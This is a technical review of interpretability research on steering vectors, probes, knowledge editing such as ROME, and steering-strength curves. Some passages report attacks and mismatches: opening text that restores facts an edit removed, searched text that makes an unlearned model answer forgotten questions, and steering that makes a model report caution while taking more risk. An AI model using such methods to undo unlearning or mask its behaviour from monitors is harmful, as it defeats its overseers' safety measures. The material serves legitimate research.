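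An answer is accessible at a layer if it already ranks first there, as when "France" ranks first for the prompt "Paris is the capital of". Billa tested Gemma-2-2B on five kinds of task, including arithmetic and geography. On all five, accessibility was zero up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. A trained probe scored above 93 per cent at every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect.

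Entity steering showed the same contrast. When Billa steered prompts about London towards "Paris" at layer 22, where accessibility was 0.20, Gemma completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method had no effect at layer 13, where accessibility was zero.

To compare concepts, Billa built 25 sets of prompts, each with two possible answers and a consistent format. Across 24 of these sets and five models, a concept's highest accessibility correlated strongly with the largest increase that steering produced in the target word's probability (rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91). But across tasks with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant.

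Part of the high correlation comes from concepts with almost no accessibility, which steering also barely affected. Among concepts with an accessibility above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, but stayed at 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models. Steering also had little effect on some accessible concepts. Gender had an accessibility of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the word's starting probability of about 0.4, which left less room for an increase. Parity (odd or even) had an accessibility of 0.27, but the rise was only 0.003 because the steering direction, read through the unembedding matrix, ranked "odd" only 13,440th.

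Billa's explanation for the measure's success is essentially the frozen prediction. If the unembedding matrix converts the added vector into a higher score for the target word, steering should make that word more likely. This explanation suits late layers and single-word answers, which the experiments tested, but it may not extend to longer behaviours. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the word for the target emotion typically entered the top 50 candidates only at layer 23, three layers after the best steering layer, and steering at layers 25 to 27 did almost nothing. Sinii and colleagues also improved mathematical answers with a vector at layer 0. Low accessibility is therefore a good reason to doubt that a simple vector will make one particular word more likely, but not to doubt that steering can change a whole answer.

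### When the output changes and the probe score doesn't

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch in a circuit-tracing study, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*. They used cross-layer transcoders, networks that approximate the outputs of a model's MLPs with many sparse features. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed most to a concept probe's score and which contributed most to the next token's logit. They then ablated the features that appeared in only one of the two sets. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B, on 50 prompts per concept.

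| Concept | Original probe score | Probe-only features ablated: change in score | Next tokens changed | Output-only features ablated: change in score | Next tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.52 | −61.24 | 0% | −0.70 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.31 | −40.42 | 0% | +0.39 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.44 | +5.05 | 0% | +0.53 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.87 | −12.03 | 25% | −0.03 | 100% |

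For reasoning, one ablation changed 92 per cent of the next tokens but hardly moved the probe score, while the other changed no tokens and moved the score by about a quarter. A researcher using this probe to monitor the first ablation would have missed a large change in the output.

Palit and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts and produces tokens through separable mechanisms. But they selected features that affected one target and not the other, which makes a separation likely. The features shared by the two sets also mattered, and for truthfulness, ablating them lowered the score by 38.94 and changed 67 per cent of the next tokens. The output-only sets were 1.8 to 4.2 times as large as the probe-only sets, so ablating random sets of the same sizes would show how much of the difference comes from the number of features.

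The behavioural measure is also narrow. The next token can change without becoming more or less toxic, truthful or positive, so the experiment doesn't show that these concepts have no effect on related behaviour. The reasoning result is the hardest to interpret, because the probe gave every test prompt a negative score and ablation moved the scores towards zero. Palit and colleagues interpret the probe as detecting an absence of reasoning in these prompts.

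### When a model reports one thing and does another

Steering may change only one kind of behaviour. In *Representational Control Over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared their self-reported risk-taking on two questionnaires with their behaviour in two games. In the games, turning over more cards or pumping up a balloon further increases both the reward and the risk of losing it.

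Steering vectors were built in nine ways, and their effects were compared with those of random vectors. An effect counted only if it was in the intended direction and more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of the random vectors.

| Source of the vector | Effects on the games that counted | Effects on self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of personality or attitudes to risk | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 counted |
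| The model's own choices in a game | 16 of 16 | median of 1.8 standard deviations, below the threshold |
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in a game | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 counted |

Someone relying on a questionnaire would therefore have concluded that the personality vectors made the models more inclined to take risks, although the models' play didn't change. They would also have mostly missed the vectors with the largest effect on play. Even at up to eight times the usual steering strength, the personality vectors didn't affect the games.

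The instruction vectors seemed to affect both, but much of their effect on the games came from cues about quantity, such as an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed twelve directions for this kind of shortcut from the vectors, only 32 per cent of the effect on the games remained. The vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74 per cent, but they had only 7 per cent of their original effect on the other game. They seem to represent a way of playing one game more than a general willingness to take risks.

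Two vectors can also point in separate directions at first but depend on the same directions later in the model. A vector kept about 92 per cent of its effect on the games when the other behaviour-moving family's directions were removed from it. When those directions were instead removed from the model's activations at every layer, the instruction vectors kept 61 per cent of their effect and the own-choice vectors kept 40 per cent. Some of this extra loss may come from damage to the model's ability to answer at all, which Kocielnik and colleagues saw when they removed the shortcut directions from activations during the questionnaires.

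Finally, they combined a vector that changed how the model played with one that changed its self-reports. When both pushed in the same direction, reported and actual risk-taking moved together in 91 per cent of cases. Reversing the self-report vector made the two move in opposite directions in 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A steered model could therefore report more caution while taking more risk. The experiments cover one trait and single decisions, measured by the probabilities of possible answers, so they don't show whether reports and behaviour would also diverge over a long task.

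### The subspace illusion

When representation and behaviour both change as predicted, the behaviour may still have changed through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed how a common test can produce this result in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* The test takes two prompts that differ in some feature, and copies the part of the activation along one direction v from the second prompt into the first:

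h′ = h₁ + [(h₂ − h₁)·v] v

Suppose the feature changes the activation only along a unit vector u, from −1 on the first prompt to 1 on the second, and later layers don't use u. They use another unit vector w, orthogonal to u, but the activation's component along w is 0 on both prompts. Let v = (u + w)/√2. The activations differ by 2u, which has component √2 along v, so copying the component along v from the second prompt to the first adds √2·v = u + w. This raises the component along w from 0 to 1, which changes the output.

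The intervention converted a difference along u into a change along w that the model never makes on these prompts. Since u has no influence on the output and w contains no information about the feature, the result does not show that the model uses v to carry the feature to the output. Searching for a direction that changes the output can easily produce such a combination, because the search selects directions by their effect on the output, not by whether the model normally uses them.

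Copying the whole activation is a useful check. In the example, it moves u to 1 and leaves w at 0, so the output stays the same. Makelov and colleagues found a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small that failed this check on the indirect-object task. Copying only that direction changed the model's preference between the names much more than copying the layer's whole activation did.

In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion also covers explanations that researchers would normally accept. They also argued that the illusions found in practice were artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

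A network with two neurons illustrates the first objection. Suppose the output is the sum of the neurons, and on every test prompt the first neuron equals the feature and the second equals its negative. The direction of the first neuron, (1, 0), is the sum of (½, ½) and (½, −½). The output depends only on the first part, along which the activation never varies, while the activation varies only along the second part, which has no effect on the output. Copying the first neuron's value therefore meets the definition of an illusion. Yet that neuron does contain the feature and does feed into the output, where the second neuron cancels it.

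The reply weakens the case for calling an explanation false because a component is ignored, but an intervention can still succeed through a dormant pathway. In the two-neuron network, copying one neuron supports the claim that this neuron can influence the output, but not the claim that the feature determines the output on these prompts. Copying both neurons shows that the feature doesn't determine it. How often the problem arises in practice is unclear, because Liu and Chen's estimates varied widely between models and their test missed some kinds of unusual pathway.

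### Testing in both directions

A more demanding test is to change activations and watch the outputs, then choose outputs and search for activations that produce them. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did both in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They worked mainly at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?"

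The average activations for the seven days of the week lie on a loop, with neighbouring days next to each other. The answer probabilities have a similar structure. When Friday is the model's most likely answer, most of the remaining probability is on Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted one curve through the activations and another through the probabilities. They did the same for months, letters and ages.

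In the first half of the test, they moved the activation from one answer to another in small steps, either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. To measure how natural the outputs were, they used the distance

d(p, q) = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

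between the steered probabilities p and the nearest natural ones q, which is zero when the two are identical. They accumulated this distance along each path, so a lower total means more natural outputs.

In the second half, they chose a path along the curve of natural outputs and searched for activations that would reproduce it. They then measured how closely those activations followed the fitted activation curve, using an R² where 1 is a perfect match.

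| Task | Output distance: curve | Output distance: straight line | R² of activations found by the search | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The first half shows that natural activations lead to more natural outputs, and the second shows that natural outputs lead back towards natural activations. The two results together are better evidence of a real link than either alone, especially since straight lines did worse in both directions on every task. The match was much looser for ages than for the other tasks.

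However, the second half can show only a limited amount about dormant pathways, because Wurgaft and colleagues searched only 32 dimensions, taken from those along which natural activations vary most. A dormant direction barely varies on natural inputs, so the search would mostly have excluded it. Different activations can produce the same output, so the result doesn't rule out others that would produce the same outputs by an unusual route. Layer 28 is also close to the end of a 32-layer model, so few layers remained that could cancel or redirect the changes.

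### Tracking the effect prompt by prompt

Even if representation and behaviour both move in the expected direction on average, they may not move together across prompts. To check, a researcher could apply the same intervention to four prompts and compare the downstream shift for each prompt with the changes in two behaviours.

| Prompt | Downstream shift | Change in behaviour A | Change in behaviour B |
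|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | −1 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **2** | **2** |

Both behaviours rose by 2 on average. But across prompts, the change in A has a correlation of 1 with the shift in the representation, while the change in B has a correlation of −0.96, and B falls on the prompt with the largest shift. B's average alone would hide both the negative correlation and the fall. Real steering vectors can also change behaviour in the wrong direction on some prompts while the average looks right.

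To test tracking on a real model, a researcher can run each prompt with and without the intervention at one fixed strength. For prompt i, let sᵢ be the shift along the feature's direction at a later layer, at the token where the model answers, and let bᵢ be the change in behaviour. The researcher then fits

bᵢ = a + k·sᵢ

and checks whether the slope k has the predicted sign. It also helps to plot the individual prompts, count how many changed in the wrong direction, and repeat the test with random vectors of the same length. A change in logits is usually a better measure of bᵢ than a change in the final answer, because the answer can stay the same while the model's preference moves.

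Measuring the shift at a later layer matters here too, because at the intervention site the added shift is α on every prompt and can't explain why some prompts respond more than others. If the later shift also hardly varies, its correlation with the behavioural change can be near zero even when the representation fully controls the behaviour. Conversely, pooling several intervention strengths can produce a correlation even if the shift and the behavioural change are unrelated at each strength, because stronger interventions tend to increase both.

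Differences between prompts can also create a false correlation. Walsh and Barkett found one when they compared wagers with the unsteered model's projection on the realisation direction. Prompts with a projection one standard deviation higher had wagers 84.44 francs larger. After they controlled for the prompt's subject, the sums of money and other differences, the gap fell to 5.21 francs and was no longer statistically significant.

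They then compared the two prompts in each matched pair, which differed in whether the outcome was realised. The difference in projection correlated at only 0.072 with the difference in wager and 0.001 with the difference in risk level. Since natural differences along the direction didn't predict the model's choices either, it is less likely that the steering failed only because the added vector was unnatural. The comparison doesn't measure how far the steering shift propagated, because it used natural variation.

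## After a fact is edited, does the old answer return and do the consequences follow?

An edit changes a model's weights, so its effects should appear in every prompt that depends on the edited fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In this "locate-and-edit" method, researchers first look for where the model stores a fact and then rewrite the weights there.

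Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to locate facts. For example, a model answers "Seattle" when given "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle" to make that answer less likely, then restored the original activation at one token and layer at a time. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token brought back 8.7 points. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts at that token, and that attention in later layers copies them to the position where the model answers.

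ROME treats the second weight matrix W of one MLP as a memory that turns a "key" into a "value". To move the Space Needle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Average the MLP's internal activations at "Needle" over several short texts. This gives the key k*.
2. Search for an MLP output v* at that token that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a".
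3. Change W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The new matrix is

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

and C describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output changes in the same direction but by a fraction of the amount:

fraction = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / [(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*]

If C were the identity matrix and all keys had the same length, this fraction would be the cosine between the two keys. A new wording whose key has a cosine of 0.8 with k* would then get 80 per cent of the intended change.

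The search in step 2 runs all the later layers, so v* already accounts for any compensation on the prompts used in the search. Success on those prompts is therefore weak evidence about other prompts. In GPT-J (6 billion parameters), the new answer was more likely than the old one on 99.9 per cent of edited prompts and 99.1 per cent of reworded ones. But this score only compares the two answers, so it doesn't show that the edit removed the old one.

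### What should change after the Space Needle moves?

| Predicted result | Measurement |
|---|---|
| The edited layer writes the new value at "Needle" | Compare its output there with v* on prompts that ROME didn't use |
| Later layers carry "Paris" to the last token | Apply the unembedding after each layer and compare the logits of "Paris" and "Seattle" |
| The model answers "Paris" under new wording | Let the model answer freely and count the share of "Paris" |
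| "Seattle" doesn't return | Put text about Seattle before the question and, as a control, text about a third city |
| The Space Needle's country is France | Ask for its country, and separately ask which country Paris is in |
| The river through its city is the Seine | Ask the two-step question, then each step separately |
| Other Seattle landmarks stay in Seattle, and the tower's opening year stays the same | Ask the same questions before and after the edit |

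Meng and colleagues found that ROME edits a fact in one direction only, so changing the reverse statement takes a second edit. Researchers therefore shouldn't expect an edit to the Space Needle's location to remove it from the model's list of Seattle landmarks. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports the same weakness in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, where ROME scored much lower on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited statement itself.

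### Does the edit have to be where the fact is stored?

If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at the layer where causal tracing locates that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* on 652 facts that GPT-J answered correctly. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise. The correlation between success and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers.

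The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Average success was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so much of the variance probably comes from the last layer's poor results. This makes the first figure less useful for choosing a layer than it sounds. Tracing was also not linked to success on reworded prompts, with other editing methods or in GPT-2 XL. Even when Hase and colleagues designed an editing task to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible, tracing explained only about 3 per cent more of the variance.

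Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from other layers. A successful edit would then be poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact, and the original fact could remain elsewhere in the model. It could be in weights outside the MLPs, since Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) found in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that erasure methods limited to MLPs miss knowledge in the token embeddings.

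In *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found some support for overriding. After ROME edits to GPT-J, the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46 per cent of cases. This evidence is only suggestive, because a famous city might rank in the top ten for any question about a location.

### When the old answer returns

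Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to ordinary prompts but the old one when the prompt begins with certain text. In their example, an edit changes the model's answer for the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, but the old answer returns if the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

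The experiment used three kinds of opening text: an encyclopaedia summary of the old answer, the old answer repeated several times, and a question containing it. The table shows how often the model then gave the old answer when edited with ROME or with AlphaEdit, a later method designed to disturb other facts less. Without the opening text, both methods made the new answer more likely than the old one in at least 98 per cent of cases.

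| Model | Method | Summary | Repetition | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ROME | 56% | 53% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 54% | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ROME | 60% | 49% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 55% |

Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which the old answer had already returned after an edit by ROME or one of two other methods. The high rates are partly a result of that selection, so they don't show how often edits fail in general. The results still show that many failures can occur despite a near-perfect score on the edited prompt.

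To trace the old answer's return, they ran each edited model with and without the opening text, then copied the residual stream at one token and layer from the run with the text into the run without it. At the subject's last token, copying from early layers made the new answer less likely. In Llama, the opening text also made the new answer harder to read from that token at around layers 5 to 15. But the old answer still ranked below the new one there, so the text seems to have weakened the edit without restoring the old fact. One possible explanation, based on ROME's formula, is that the opening text changes the key at the subject, so the edited layer delivers less of the intended change.

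When Xie and colleagues copied the stream at the prompt's last token from the later layers, the old answer returned and overtook the new one. Some late attention layers had added it to the stream, while the MLPs generally made it less likely. In Llama edited with ROME, zeroing the attention heads that most strongly promoted the old answer lowered its probability from 57 to 36 per cent and raised the new answer's from 16 to 21 per cent. After zeroing, the old answer was still ahead on average in all six combinations of model and editing method. Either these heads explain only part of its return, or other components compensated for the zeroed heads, as happens in self-repair.

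Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge. But every opening text was about the old answer or included it, so the heads may have copied it from the prompt, as the name mover heads in GPT-2 small do. Repeating a third answer, one that was never correct, in the opening text would help test this. If the model gave that answer as often as it gave the old one, copying would be enough to explain the result.

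Copying does not explain a related experiment as easily. Xie and colleagues trained a small Llama model to forget certain topics, selected questions that it then declined to answer, and searched for added text that made it give the original answer again. Late attention heads again promoted the original answer. Removing the most important tenth of the directions in their output weights lowered the answer's probability from 54 to 29 per cent. The experiment covered only 50 examples, all chosen because the search had found text that worked.

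### Do the consequences follow?

An edited model that never goes back to answering "Seattle" may still place the Space Needle in the United States. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, called the changes that should follow from an edit ripple effects and built RippleEdits, a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, to test for them. It checks whether logical consequences follow, whether the new fact combines with others, whether it applies to the subject's other names, and whether unrelated facts stay unchanged. Three editing methods did poorly on most of these tests across five models. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked best, which suggests that the models could often draw the consequences but the weight edits didn't lead them to.

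In the same year, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested questions that require combining several facts. For example, if an edit changes who the model names as British prime minister, its answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of such questions correctly before editing. After ROME edits it recalled 88.3 per cent of the edited facts but answered only 7.4 per cent of the multi-step questions correctly. MEMIT, an extension of ROME that edits several layers, raised recall to 96.2 per cent, but accuracy on the multi-step questions was 7.0 per cent.

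He and colleagues explain part of this gap by the order in which a model looks up facts. To answer "Which country is the tallest building in the world located in?", the model first has to identify the Burj Khalifa and then find its country. An edit can change the first fact, so that the tallest building is the Eiffel Tower and the answer is France, or the second, so that the Burj Khalifa is in Spain. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy in per cent.

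| Layers edited | First fact edited: recall | Two-step answer | Second fact edited: recall | Two-step answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 |

The question doesn't mention "Burj Khalifa", so if the model works out that name only around layer 12, for example, an edit at layer 5 comes too early to supply the new country. Later edits avoid this problem but are harder to recall when the prompt is reworded. He et al. found that the cosine similarity between the keys for the original and reworded prompts fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to 0.50 at layer 25, so a late edit probably produces less of its intended change.

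The whole gain from copying the edit into six layers, which seems to solve both problems, comes from edits to the second fact. The correct answer to the questions about those edits is the edited answer itself, so a model that gives "Spain" too readily will also score well. There are signs that the model does this. With six layers edited, it preferred the true answer for only 17 per cent of similar subjects whose answers should not have changed, compared with 76 per cent when only layer 5 was edited. Its text also became much more repetitive.

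In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested, among other things, whether an implanted fact carries over to related contexts. Weight edits aimed at particular components failed to implant facts deeply. Training on generated documents consistent with the new fact often succeeded, although facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile.

Scores on ripple tests also depend on which edits researchers count. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which tests models that generate text by filling in masked words, reports RippleEdits scores only for edits that passed an initial check. Between 18 and 99 edits passed, depending on the model and method. A method that made only a few easy edits could therefore appear to handle consequences well.

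Edits can also change facts that should stay the same. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for removing biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B. All eight lowered accuracy more on topics close to the target than on distant ones. But closeness in meaning may not predict every side effect. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) reports that edits can affect facts far from those expected to change, and predicts which ones by measuring how much the model's representations of different facts overlap.

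### Restored answers and unreached consequences

Suppose a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris still says it is in the United States. The edit may have put "Paris" ahead in the middle layers before "Seattle" returned in later ones. Or the model may link the Space Needle directly to the United States without using its city, so the edit never affected the answer. To tell these apart, a researcher can read the logits of both cities after each layer, at "Needle" and at the last token. If "Paris" leads early and then loses its lead, this suggests that the old answer returned. If "Paris" leads when the researcher asks for the city but never when they ask for the country, the edit probably didn't affect how the model computes the country.

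If the old answer returns after an edit, comparing the edited model with the unedited one can show whether later layers were compensating. Suppose a late head adds 4 to the logit of "Seattle" after the edit. If it also added 4 on the same prompt before the edit, it is an independent source of the old answer that the edit missed. If it added only 1 before, the other 3 are compensation. Xie and colleagues compared prompts within the edited model, so their results don't show which of these happened.

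Asking the model to write out each step is a useful test of whether an edit failed to change an answer that should follow from it. In MQuAKE, this raised GPT-J's accuracy after ROME edits from 7.4 to 19.9 per cent, while accuracy before editing hardly changed. The model could therefore use some edits when it wrote out the steps that had no effect when it had to combine the facts internally.

A model can work out the consequence of an edit and still give a wrong answer. After edits to the first fact at layer 5, GPT-J sometimes gave an intermediate answer, such as "Eiffel Tower" when the question asked for a country. When He and colleagues removed these intermediate answers from the model's options, 30 per cent of the questions it then got right were ones that the intermediate answer had blocked, compared with 3 per cent in the unedited model.

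## What does the curve of effect against intervention strength reveal?

A dose-response curve plots an intervention's effect at several strengths, which can distinguish some possibilities that a measurement at one strength leaves open. If a steering vector has no effect at strength α = 4, it may be too weak, later layers may be cancelling it, or it may be so strong that the model no longer writes sensible text. If it has a moderate effect, a higher strength might increase the effect, leave it unchanged or reverse it.

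Five shapes are common. Later layers could produce any of them, but so could something else.

| Shape | How later layers could produce it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | They cancel or amplify the same share at every strength | The vector reaches the output unchanged |
| Threshold: no effect, then a sudden one | They cancel weak vectors completely but not strong ones | The score counts final answers, which change only when one logit overtakes another |
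| Saturation: the effect levels off | They cancel a growing share | The score has reached its maximum |
| Rise and fall | They turn a strong vector into something else | Another word overtakes the intended one, or the text breaks down |
| Reversal: the effect changes sign | They overcorrect | Broken text counts as the opposite behaviour |

### Why probabilities bend without any later layers

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derive these curves in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model gives each context (the text so far) its own vector h and multiplies h by a matrix W to get the logits. They assume that every word belongs to one concept, that each context contains words from only one concept, and that a word is more likely after contexts from its own concept. They also assume that training has made the model's probabilities match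 the data exactly.

The steering vector v is the average h over q contexts that express the target concept (the set P), minus the average over q contexts that don't (the set N). The steered logits are W(h + αv), so every logit changes in a straight line as α grows. Apart from a constant that all words share, the logit of word z changes by αM(z), where

M(z) = (1/q) [ Σ log p(z | c) over c in P − Σ log p(z | c) over c in N ]

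M(z), which they call the log-odds of z, measures how much more likely the word is after contexts that express the concept. It is positive for words that belong to the target concept and zero or negative for all others. If p(z) is the word's probability without steering, its probability with steering is

p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

where the sum runs over all words z′. An invented vocabulary of four words, steered towards joy, shows what this formula does. The table gives probabilities in per cent.

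| Word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| joyful | 2 | 1 | 8 | 33 | 64 | 85 |
| happy | 1 | 9 | 27 | 40 | 29 | 14 |
| table | 0 | 40 | 44 | 24 | 6 | 1 |
| sad | −1 | 50 | 20 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| **Both joy words** | | **10** | **35** | **72** | **93** | **99** |

"Happy" belongs to the target concept, but its probability peaks and then falls. The reason is that probabilities must add up to 1, so words compete. The rate at which a word's probability changes is

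dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) [M(z) − M̄(α)]

where M̄(α) is the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. A word gains while its M is above this average and loses once it is below. Steering moves probability towards words with high M, so the average keeps rising and overtakes one word after another. It passes 0 before α = 1, when "table" peaks, and reaches 1 at about α = 2, when "happy" peaks. Off-target words always peak before target words because their M is lower. Only the word with the highest M gains at every strength, and the one with the lowest M always loses.

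The total probability of the target concept rises with intervention strength in an S-shape, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the probability approaches 100 per cent.

No layer follows the intervention in this model, so no later layer can compensate for it. Yet a researcher who plotted only the probability of "happy" might conclude that later layers had begun to counteract the vector after α = 2. The shape of a probability curve therefore can't show compensation by itself. Plotting the difference between two logits avoids this bending. Here, the logit of "happy" minus the logit of "sad" rises by exactly 2 for each unit of α. In a transformer, the final normalisation can bend this line too, so researchers also need to plot the downstream shift.

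The theory also describes how steering affects the model's loss, the usual measure of how badly it predicts text. Near α = 0,

change in loss ≈ ½ · Var(M) · α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the words the model might predict, averaged over contexts. The formula has no term proportional to α, because the unsteered model already matches the data and a small push in either direction makes its predictions worse. In the four-word example, a strength of 0.1 raises the loss by about 0.0024 nats (the unit of the loss), and doubling the strength raises it by about 0.0099, roughly four times as much. A first-order estimate would predict no change at all. A test at low strength can therefore make steering look almost free, even though the cost soon grows.

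### From the simple model to real transformers

Later layers respond to the steering vector, but the normalisation before each layer limits the size of its output, however long the vector becomes. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, as the intervention strength α grows, the logits approach those the model would produce if the final residual stream contained only the steering vector. In that limit the prompt no longer affects the output, and the loss levels off.

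The same limit applies to compensation, so as the strength becomes very high, later layers can cancel only a shrinking share of the vector. A falling share is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism that fails at a threshold.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the theory on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, and on twelve concepts, including joy, evil and coding. They followed the eight words that were most likely at α = 200, an extreme intervention strength. As the theory predicts, the probabilities of most of these words rose and then fell as α increased, while a few kept rising. Because they selected the words this way, the test provides little evidence about the rest of the vocabulary.

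The simple model predicts that the words with the highest M become the most probable at high strengths. In the real models, this was generally true for steering at the last layer but not at intermediate layers. The prediction probably fails there because M reflects what later layers normally do with the difference between the two sets of contexts, whereas they barely change an extremely strong vector. A curve with the predicted shape therefore doesn't show that later layers had no influence.

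The results for the loss were clearer. On a million tokens of web text, the loss rose as α moved away from 0 in either direction and levelled off at large strengths in all the models.

To measure the concept's presence in whole answers, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every strength and asked Gemma 3 12B to judge whether the concept appeared. Most curves were roughly S-shaped, with more exceptions at early layers and for harder concepts such as lying. When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil, the curve rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came from words like "cold" and "sad", which the judge had wrongly counted as evil, and stricter instructions for the judge removed most of it. Without that check, the dip could have been mistaken for later layers counteracting the steering at moderate strengths.

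Sampling can also create a false threshold. If steering makes a word ten times as likely, from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the word will still rarely appear in a few hundred samples. The count stays near zero while the logit rises, and then seems to jump.

### Slopes, and prompts that move the wrong way

At modest strengths, a behaviour's score can change almost linearly with the strength of the intervention. Ong and colleagues tested each steering vector at five strengths, all within the range that left the text intact, and collected four answers per prompt at each strength. They counted an answer as intact if it was not too repetitive and its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under the unsteered model, was at most 20 per cent above normal. For each prompt, they fitted a line relating the behaviour's score to the strength.

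A statistical test rejected a straight line for 12 to 23 per cent of prompts, depending on the model, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. Adding a curved term typically explained only another 6 to 7.5 per cent of the variance, so the response was close to linear, but partly because the analysis excluded the strengths at which the text broke down. A straight line also doesn't rule out compensation. If later layers cancelled half of the vector at every strength, the line would have half the slope but still be straight.

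The slope itself can serve as a measure of how well steering works. In 2024, Tan and colleagues introduced a steerability score of this kind in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied it to Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of questions with two possible answers. The score starts from the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. Braun averaged this difference over 500 prompts at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a line. For these strengths, the slope is

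S = Σ αₖ m̄(αₖ) / 7

where m̄(αₖ) is the average logit difference at strength αₖ. The 7 is the sum of the squared strengths.

The score uses logits, so competition between words can't bend the curve. Any curvature that remains might reveal a nonlinear response in later layers, but reducing the curve to a slope discards it. The slope can also be zero even when steering has an effect. If the logit difference rises by 2 for each unit of strength in either direction, the two halves of the curve cancel and S is 0.

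The average can also hide prompts on which steering backfires. Braun calls a prompt "anti-steerable" if steering towards a behaviour lowers its logit difference. Tan and colleagues found that steering had the opposite of its intended effect on a significant portion of prompts, partly because models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B" or "Yes" over "No".

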